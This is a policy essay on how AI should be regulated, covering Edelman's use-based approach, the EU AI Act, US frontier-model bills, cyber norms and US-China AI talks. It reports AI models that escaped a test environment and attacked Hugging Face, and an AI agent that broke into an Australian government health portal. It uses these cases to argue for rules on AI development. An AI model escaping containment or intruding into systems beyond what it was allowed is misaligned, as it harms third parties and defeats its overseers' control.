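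Accidents during development are even harder for Edelman's approach to address. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI was testing unreleased models on cybersecurity problems in a supposedly closed environment. Instead of solving the problems, the models looked for answers online. They had plenty of time and computing power and nobody was monitoring them, so they kept trying until they got out, and then attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Other experiments led to attacks on government websites in Australia and the United States. These models had no customers and did not belong to any sector. Laws against hacking or negligence might apply afterwards, but they do not specify how secure a laboratory's test environment must be.

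Counting the testing of a model as a use of AI would fit the wording of Edelman's argument but give up most of its substance, because the rules would then apply to AI development itself, and it is hard to think of an existing agency that would enforce them.

Alexander Pascal, who worked on AI policy in the Biden administration and now runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, gave better replies in an interview with Farrar (2026) in *Harvard Expert*. He asked why AI should be treated differently from other products. He thinks frontier models get a disproportionate share of policymakers' attention, when most people will encounter AI in finance, healthcare, employment and education. He also argues that officials don't need deep technical knowledge to regulate AI, because they understand people and what matters to them. But Pascal supports Edelman's case only in part. He wants oversight of how companies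 develop AI, and he called the Hugging Face episode a wake-up call about autonomous agents. Treating AI like other products may also lead to quite strict rules, since regulators inspect medicines and aircraft long before anyone uses them.

A speaker on *Is Business Broken?*, a podcast from the MIT Schwarzman College of Computing, proposed regulating AI wherever the law already regulates people who do the same work. Doctors need certification before they can diagnose a patient, so a chatbot that gives medical advice should be subject to medical rules even if it can also do other things, such as write poems. This approach extends existing law neatly to general-purpose models, but it doesn't help with a model that escapes its test environment.

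The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) argues that because nobody knows how AI will develop, governments should apply existing laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety while they gather evidence, and avoid regulatory costs that they cannot reverse. Arbel and his co-authors start from the same uncertainty but recommend precaution. The better choice depends largely on which mistake would be harder to undo. Waiting is sensible for most lending software, where a regulator can order changes and compensate the victims. It is much riskier where a single failure could do very widespread damage, and none of Edelman's examples is of that kind.

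### The EU AI Act

The European Union passed a single law, the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, but it is built mainly around a list of uses. It bans a few, such as social scoring, places strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as hiring and credit, and leaves most of the rest alone. It also makes distinctions like those in Edelman's cancer and autopilot examples. Its right to an explanation covers decisions in listed fields such as employment, but not AI that counts as high-risk only because it is part of a medical device. Aircraft remain largely under aviation law. A single law can therefore treat different uses differently, which weakens his case for 20 or 30 laws.

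The list of uses was not enough. After ChatGPT appeared, the EU "scrambled" to amend the draft to cover generative models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The final Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

The Act's rules for models began to apply in August 2025. Its rules for high-risk uses, the part that most resembles Edelman's approach, were due to follow a year or more later, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, in some cases until August 2028.

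The rules for models have their own weaknesses, and evidently do not guarantee that regulators will hear when a model goes wrong. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. It also has not said whether it told the AI Office about its breach of an Australian government health portal that June. The institute thinks legal uncertainty about what companies must report may be part of the reason.

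### Three bills in the US Congress

American legislators are now proposing rules for models as well. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, none of which was law in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Who would test the models | Main differences |
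|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft by Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Binding standards, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow, and liability for unintended actions that harm third parties |

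Edelman's 2020 article gives grounds for objecting to all three bills, because they start from the model and rely on a new regulator. But they are much narrower than the omnibus legislation he criticised. They concentrate on the most advanced models and would apparently leave ordinary decisions about loans, housing and medical treatment to the agencies that already oversee them. Someone could consistently support both his rules for mortgages and one of these bills. Arbel and his co-authors want both regulation of the technology and rules for particular applications.

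Approval before release, as proposed in the MONITOR Act, would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face attack, because the models escaped while OpenAI was still testing them. The SAFE AI Act comes closer to addressing this, since its evaluators would test models before a company used them even internally. The regulator could also require a set level of human oversight and in effect ban fully automated AI research. The revised FRONTIER Act adds self-improving AI to its categories of catastrophic risk, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), but sets no binding standards for it.

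None of the three would override stronger state laws. An earlier House draft, the Great American AI Act, would have blocked state laws on model development for three years (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*).

Speed is the best practical argument for Edelman's side. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. Laws on lending and medical devices already apply, so the agencies that enforce them could act on a harmful use of AI without waiting for Congress.

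## His diplomacy and scholarship on cyber conflict, and his views on China, weapons and disinformation

Existing law can regulate AI only if an agency or court can enforce it. Governments have no such authority above them, and Edelman has spent much of his career working on what else might restrain them. He worked first on cyberattacks, as a diplomat and then as a scholar. More recently, he has joined unofficial talks with Chinese experts about military AI.

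### The 2011 strategy and the 2013 link with Moscow

The Obama administration published its International Strategy for Cyberspace in May 2011, five months after Edelman joined the NSC staff. The strategy covered trade, policing, human rights and defence, and committed American diplomats to seek agreement on cyber norms. Officials argued that these norms needed no new body of international law, because the rules that already govern states in peace and war also apply online. They also reserved the right to answer a serious cyberattack with military force. Edelman later made a closely similar legal argument about AI, which was to start with existing law and work out how it applies.

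Obama signed the opening letter, and the document lists no drafters. Conference biographies call Edelman its primary author, which is plausible because the subject was his whole portfolio, but speakers usually supply these biographies themselves. Ryan Hass, a former White House colleague, introduced him on a 2026 podcast as the Obama administration's chief cyber diplomat. That title better fits Christopher Painter, who led the State Department's work on cyber issues from 2011.

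Obama and Vladimir Putin announced the agreement on a communication link in June 2013. The two countries' computer emergency teams would exchange technical details of malicious software. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which have passed messages about missile launches since the late 1980s, would also carry questions about cyber incidents. A secure telephone line would connect the White House cybersecurity coordinator with a senior official of Russia's Security Council. If an attack appeared to come from the other country, an official could ask about it before anyone retaliated.

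Edelman probably worked on the earlier stages of the deal to add cyber issues to the hotline, and others finished it. The two governments had been negotiating since 2011, and he left the NSC's cyber post in 2012, a year before the announcement. Some biographies nonetheless say that he oversaw the addition. In October 2016 the Obama administration used the nuclear centres' channel to warn Russia against interfering in the presidential election. The channel delivered the message, but such a link mainly helps prevent misunderstandings, and the Russian interference was deliberate.

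### What might restrain a cyberattack

Edelman says his book grew out of frustration with government. In 2008 he sat in a meeting about whether the United States should go after a particular target by cyber means. Almost ten years later he was in the same room arguing about the same question. Of the 30 people there, 29 were new, and few of the lessons from the first decision had survived, he recalled in the MIT Center for International Studies' *précis Interview* (2019).

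Edelman had already studied the underlying problem at Oxford, where *Cyberattacks in international relations* (Edelman, 2013) examined what might restrain states from using cyberattacks even when an attack would bring a military advantage. He considered deterrence, the law on when states may resort to force, and the law on how they may fight. He picked out the most important features of cyberattacks and compared them with earlier weapons and tactics that shared those features. This is a sensible way to study something with few precedents, but the comparison depends heavily on which feature one picks. For example, an attack that shuts down a country's banks looks rather like a blockade if the important feature is economic pressure, and more like poison gas if it is indiscriminate harm to civilians.

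Edelman (2024) examines the same three restraints at greater length in *Rethinking Cyber Warfare*. He defines a cyberattack as coercion or sabotage that disrupts or destroys information systems or critical infrastructure and has a significant effect on national security. This definition excludes spying and ordinary theft. His first example is the 2007 attack on Estonia, which he attributes to Russia and considers the first state cyberattack aimed at a national-security result.

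He thinks conventional deterrence is weak against cyberattacks. A government considering a nuclear strike can be fairly sure that retaliation would do it more harm than the strike could do it good, but one considering a cyberattack may doubt that the victim will identify it with enough certainty to act, or may expect a response it can live with, such as sanctions or a public denunciation. Cyberweapons also make poor deterrents, because a state that shows one off to frighten a rival may reveal which security hole the rival needs to close. Gerstell, who was general counsel of the National Security Agency from 2015 to 2020, found this part of the book persuasive in *What Drives — and Deters — Cyber Warfare?*

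Edelman sees more promise in what he calls "structural deterrence", in which states use alliances and law to shape the international environment to favour their strengths. Gerstell gives the example that China might hold back from an attack because it could damage trade and political relations with a wide group of Western democracies, as well as with the victim.

International law also helps somewhat, because even authoritarian governments like to appear to comply with it. The United Nations Charter forbids the use of force and permits self-defence against an armed attack, but it is often unclear whether a cyberattack counts as either, or what the victim may lawfully do in response. Edelman thinks the law could help more if states settled these questions.

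He thinks the most promising restraint on cyberattacks is a shared sense of humanity, like the one behind the bans on chemical and biological weapons. Governments already agree informally that cyberattacks should not injure medical and rescue workers or cut off civilians' food and water. He outlines how this agreement might grow, over many years, into a definite norm against cyberattacks.

The historical comparisons give this idea mixed support. Gerstell counts landmines among the weapons that states have banned for humanitarian reasons, with largely effective results, but the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania decided in 2025 to leave it. Poison gas is a better precedent, although the ban became reasonably strong only after armies had used gas throughout the First World War. The review in *Choice*, which Edelman's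 publisher quotes, likens today's norm-builders to the scholars who were horrified by mustard gas early in the twentieth century, with the caveat "if this analogy holds".

The record of cyber norms is also discouraging. In July 2015 a United Nations group of experts from 20 governments, including those of the United States, Russia and China, agreed that states should not knowingly damage another country's critical infrastructure. That December, hackers whom the United States later linked to Russian military intelligence cut off electricity to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers. Kello (2021), in *Cyber legalism*, argues that Western governments rely too heavily on law. He sees a "glaring punishment problem", with other states continuing to attack Western interests despite leaders' repeated warnings about how grave this is. Very large attacks remain rare, which is consistent with Edelman's norm,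 but good defences or a lack of capable attackers would produce the same result.

Reviewers' main complaint is that the book is hard to read. Gerstell calls it elegantly written but dense, with many pages on how its argument is organised. *Survival*, a journal of strategic studies, calls it "best suited for" academics.

### Why China and Russia might accept limits

In the March 2017 interview that the Daily Herald reprinted, Edelman explained why China and Russia might agree to restrict cyberattacks. He thought China acted out of "profound insecurity" and a fear close to that of mutually assured destruction, and therefore wanted limits wherever it would give up little by accepting them. A promise not to attack dams would suit the operator of the Three Gorges Dam, and he said Chinese officials had occasionally told the Americans as much. Russia, by contrast, had a long tradition of negotiating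 with Washington on subjects where the two disagreed, which had produced nuclear arms treaties.

Both explanations look weaker now. American agencies reported in 2024 that Chinese state hackers had got into the networks of water, energy and transport operators, apparently so that China could disrupt them in a future conflict. China may still accept a limit on carrying out such attacks, even if it prepares for them. Edelman noted in the 2019 interview that such preparation raises difficult questions about a state's intentions. As for Russia, New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

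His warning to his own government has proved more accurate. Asked about Microsoft's proposal for a Geneva Convention on cyberwarfare, Edelman said that Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and Australia might write a regional treaty by themselves, and that the United States could guarantee it had no say by withdrawing from everything. A treaty on cybercrime later followed roughly this course. In 2019, despite American opposition, Russia won a vote to begin negotiations, and the UN General Assembly adopted the text in December 2024. The United States did take part, however, and was able to press for safeguards.

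In the 2019 interview, Edelman commended Trump's first administration for issuing an executive order on AI and for trying to build international consensus, which he called a departure from its usual foreign policy. He accepted that complaints that the order lacked new money and detail might be justified, and said he would judge it by the results.

### Military AI

The MIT CSAIL copy of Edelman's 2020 article has one line about weapons. He preferred a narrow approach over a general declaration that AI should aid national defence, because the narrow approach would let the Pentagon "put AI in the maintenance bay without handing it a pistol". This applies use-based governance to the armed forces, with different rules for software that predicts engine failures and software that selects targets. But a lot of military AI falls between the two. For example, a system that recommends how to respond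 to an incoming aircraft does not fire anything itself, but it may largely determine what an officer does next.

By 2026 he was most worried about systems of this sort. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI ‘race’?* (2026), a June podcast, he gave the example of a plane coming down, or an anti-aircraft system with some AI in it going wrong, when nobody can explain what happened. Each government already suspects the other of fielding the technology before it is ready, and AI shortens the time for decisions, which leaves the two sides less time to talk and calm things down. He distinguished this danger from the "killer robot scenario", which he also thought worth considering.

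He compared this with a debate about cyber conflict 15 years earlier, when people had predicted that governments would have to make every decision "at network speed". He said they were wrong because the United States mostly kept the freedom to respond when and how it chose, often by other means. He found this comforting "to some extent", but thought AI would put at least as much pressure on human judgement. He was particularly concerned about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement. He cited Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 decided that a satellite warning of American missiles was a false alarm.

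Edelman finds some hope in the pledge by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in November 2024 that humans would keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In a 2025 essay in Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*, he recalls that five years earlier serious defence officials in each country suspected the other of putting AI on or near the nuclear "button". He thinks unofficial talks helped to dispel this fear, and proposes using the same method for quantum computing and synthetic biology. Technical experts would first establish what the technology does, then keep both governments informed and learn what each was willing to promise. Those promises could gradually become norms. He adds that AI, "like cyber before it", might push powerful states to drop outdated policies.

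He means the talks between Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing. Two philanthropies, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, provided funding, and the participants met in neutral countries, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. The two sides held 14 rounds between October 2019 and June 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). After appearing on stage with his Chinese counterpart, Xiao Qian, Edelman told Brookings (2026) from Geneva that the talks rested on mutual interest because the two governments did not trust each other.

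An advantage of unofficial talks is that they can continue when official ones stop. Xiao (2026) points out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the US and Chinese governments held an AI dialogue in May 2024 and then none for more than two years. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start a new one.

It is harder to say how much the talks contributed to the nuclear pledge. Edelman has taken part in them and naturally thinks well of them. The pledge also required little of either country. The United States had already promised in 2022 to keep a human involved in actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's nuclear decisions, a broader commitment. China's agreement fits what he said in 2017 about its preference for limits that make it give up little. So the pledge is some evidence that his method can produce an undemanding promise, but not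 that it would work for a weapon either side badly wanted.

The pledge also doesn't deal with automation bias. The danger with Petrov's computer, which couldn't launch anything itself, was that a person would believe its false alarm. A president with full control over the decision to launch could still order a strike because an AI system had falsely reported an attack.

### Cyber norms as a model for AI

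Edelman explicitly compares cyber conflict with AI only on the speed of decisions and the use of talks to establish norms. Readers have to infer how far the rest of his work on cyber conflict applies to AI, and the answer seems to differ for verification, responsibility and private ownership.

Limits on training large AI models may be easier to verify than limits on cyberweapons. A government can store a cyberweapon on a laptop, whereas companies train the most advanced models in data centres that Edelman says people now measure by their electricity supply. Other governments could see these buildings from satellites, and might count the chips inside under an inspection agreement. Military uses of AI are almost as hard to verify as cyberweapons. An inspector could confirm that a drone waits for human approval before it fires, but a software update could remove that step the next day.

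Edelman said in 2019 that attributing a cyberattack can be "swift and surprising", and pointed to how quickly the United States named North Korea for hacking Sony. With AI, everyone may know whose system was involved in an incident and still disagree about whether anybody meant it to act that way. The book's definition requires coercion or sabotage, so an accident would not count. When an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health portal in June 2026, no state had attacked Australia. Deterrence and humanitarian norms influence people who are choosing whether to attack, so they would have done little to prevent it. Rules about testing and prompt reporting, perhaps with a link like the one between Washington and Moscow, seem more useful.

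Private ownership already complicates cyber norms. In 2019 Edelman observed that the same network carries the American military's traffic and people's Amazon orders, and compared it with older problems of shared resources. AI companies control shared infrastructure and also build the capability that governments want to limit. Two governments can bind their armed forces by agreement, but would need domestic law to bind the companies. They would have even less control over an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. In another essay in the 2025 Brookings collection, Patricia Kim writes that AI is easier to obtain than enriched uranium and harder to monitor, so groups outside any agreement may be the greater danger.

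### Competition with China and export controls

In 2020 Edelman was as sceptical of calls to "uniformly" export-control AI as he was of calls to regulate or ban it uniformly, because it is a tool with many purposes. This view did not require him to oppose narrower controls, such as the American restrictions that began in October 2022 on powerful chips and the equipment for making them.

On the June 2026 podcast, Edelman wondered whether those restrictions had become a "self-fulfilling prophecy". He thought Xi would have called for Chinese-made chips anyway, but might not have found enough support at home for such an expensive programme if American policy had not strengthened the nationalists. He added that "we may never know". He also thought the controls had indirectly forced Chinese laboratories to build models that need less computing power, and that a large enough gain in efficiency could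 let AI spread much faster.

Kyle Chan of Brookings, the other guest, was more definite. He thought the controls were slowing Chinese training in the short term but encouraging China to reproduce almost the entire semiconductor industry at home. The second effect is hard to measure because Beijing's push for self-reliance began well before 2022. Hass, who believes the controls have backfired, concedes this but argues that they made the push faster and larger.

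The United States is loosening some controls on chip exports while Congress considers stricter ones. A Brookings commentary describes case-by-case approval of advanced chip sales to China, capped at half the volume sold to American customers, with the government collecting 25 percent of the price. According to Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a House committee advanced several export control bills in April 2026, and a separate Chip Security Act would require companies to verify that AI chips stay where they are authorised to be.

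The commentary's support for looser rules depends on superintelligence not being imminent. Edelman's account of the competition seems to depend on a similar assumption. He told Brookings that American laboratories were "chasing the prize" of general AI while China was "chasing the application", and that national power would come from spreading AI through the economy. That is persuasive if the leading models improve steadily and rivals can copy them within months, but much less so if one laboratory's models start to improve themselves and its lead grows quickly. He mentioned recursive self-improvement only to say that he did not want to discuss it. He did say one could argue that "a form of AGI" had already arrived, whereas in 2020 he had described machine learning as upgrades to existing maths and code.

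He criticised the word "race". He thought it described a real political and economic imperative in China but was closer to a rationalisation of policy in the United States, where competition with a rival helps to win support at home. He still expected America to lead in pure innovation, because of its investors, its openness and the foreign researchers it attracts. He also counted it as an advantage that America has, for now, no "pre-market review of models". This is perhaps his clearest recent hint about the bills before Congress, since the MONITOR Act would require approval before release. But he said it in passing, in answer to a question about innovation, and did not mention safety.

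China's cheap open-weight models worried him more than its position at the frontier. He compared a closed model to eating at a restaurant and an open one to getting the recipe. Some American companies had told him privately that they were uneasy about Chinese models but used them anyway because they cost 5 percent as much as American ones. These conversations can't be verified, though the incentive is plausible. He saw a precedent in 5G, where China's strength in technical standards and manufacturing left American security officials dependent on foreign hardware. He also said Europeans feared that Washington might one day cut off access to American models, so even the threat of export controls could push allies towards Chinese ones.

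He thought electricity might matter as much as chips, and said the United States needed breakthroughs in reliable carbon-free power within five to ten years. Fusion companies hope to supply that power. The host introduced him by his posts at MIT and Brookings and did not mention that he had joined TAE Technologies, a fusion company, as policy chief. His argument about electricity is common and may well be right, but listeners should have known about his job at TAE.

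A related dispute concerns distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In early 2025 OpenAI said it had seen evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. If Chinese laboratories depend heavily on distillation, Edelman gives too much weight to the efficiency that chip controls encouraged and too little to Chinese access to American models.

Existing law offers no easy remedy. Distillation is common and not itself illegal. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use, but it is hard to enforce a contract against a company in China.

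Edelman has also appeared at events on related subjects where his own opinions are harder to establish. He moderated a Council on Foreign Relations panel on TikTok and data security. In November 2025 he and Fiona Murray spoke at MIT Technology Review's *The ABCs of AI* (2025), a 25-minute session on how companies can cope with different national AI rules. The organisers' description mentions requirements to store data locally and develop AI domestically, but it does not show what he thinks of them.

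### Disinformation

Edelman has said little in public about disinformation, and apparently nothing specific about deepfakes in elections. In the 2019 interview he called Silicon Valley's new enthusiasm for regulation a "cop-out", because platforms already had the technical means to moderate content much better. He saw a strong free-speech argument against letting the government set the standards, and thought the problem would be easier if a few companies did not dominate public discussion. In 2026 he was more concerned about fraud. He said that models far less capable than the most advanced ones can produce convincing documents for email scams a thousand times faster than before. But he also expected AI to help defenders, since so much existing software is badly secured.
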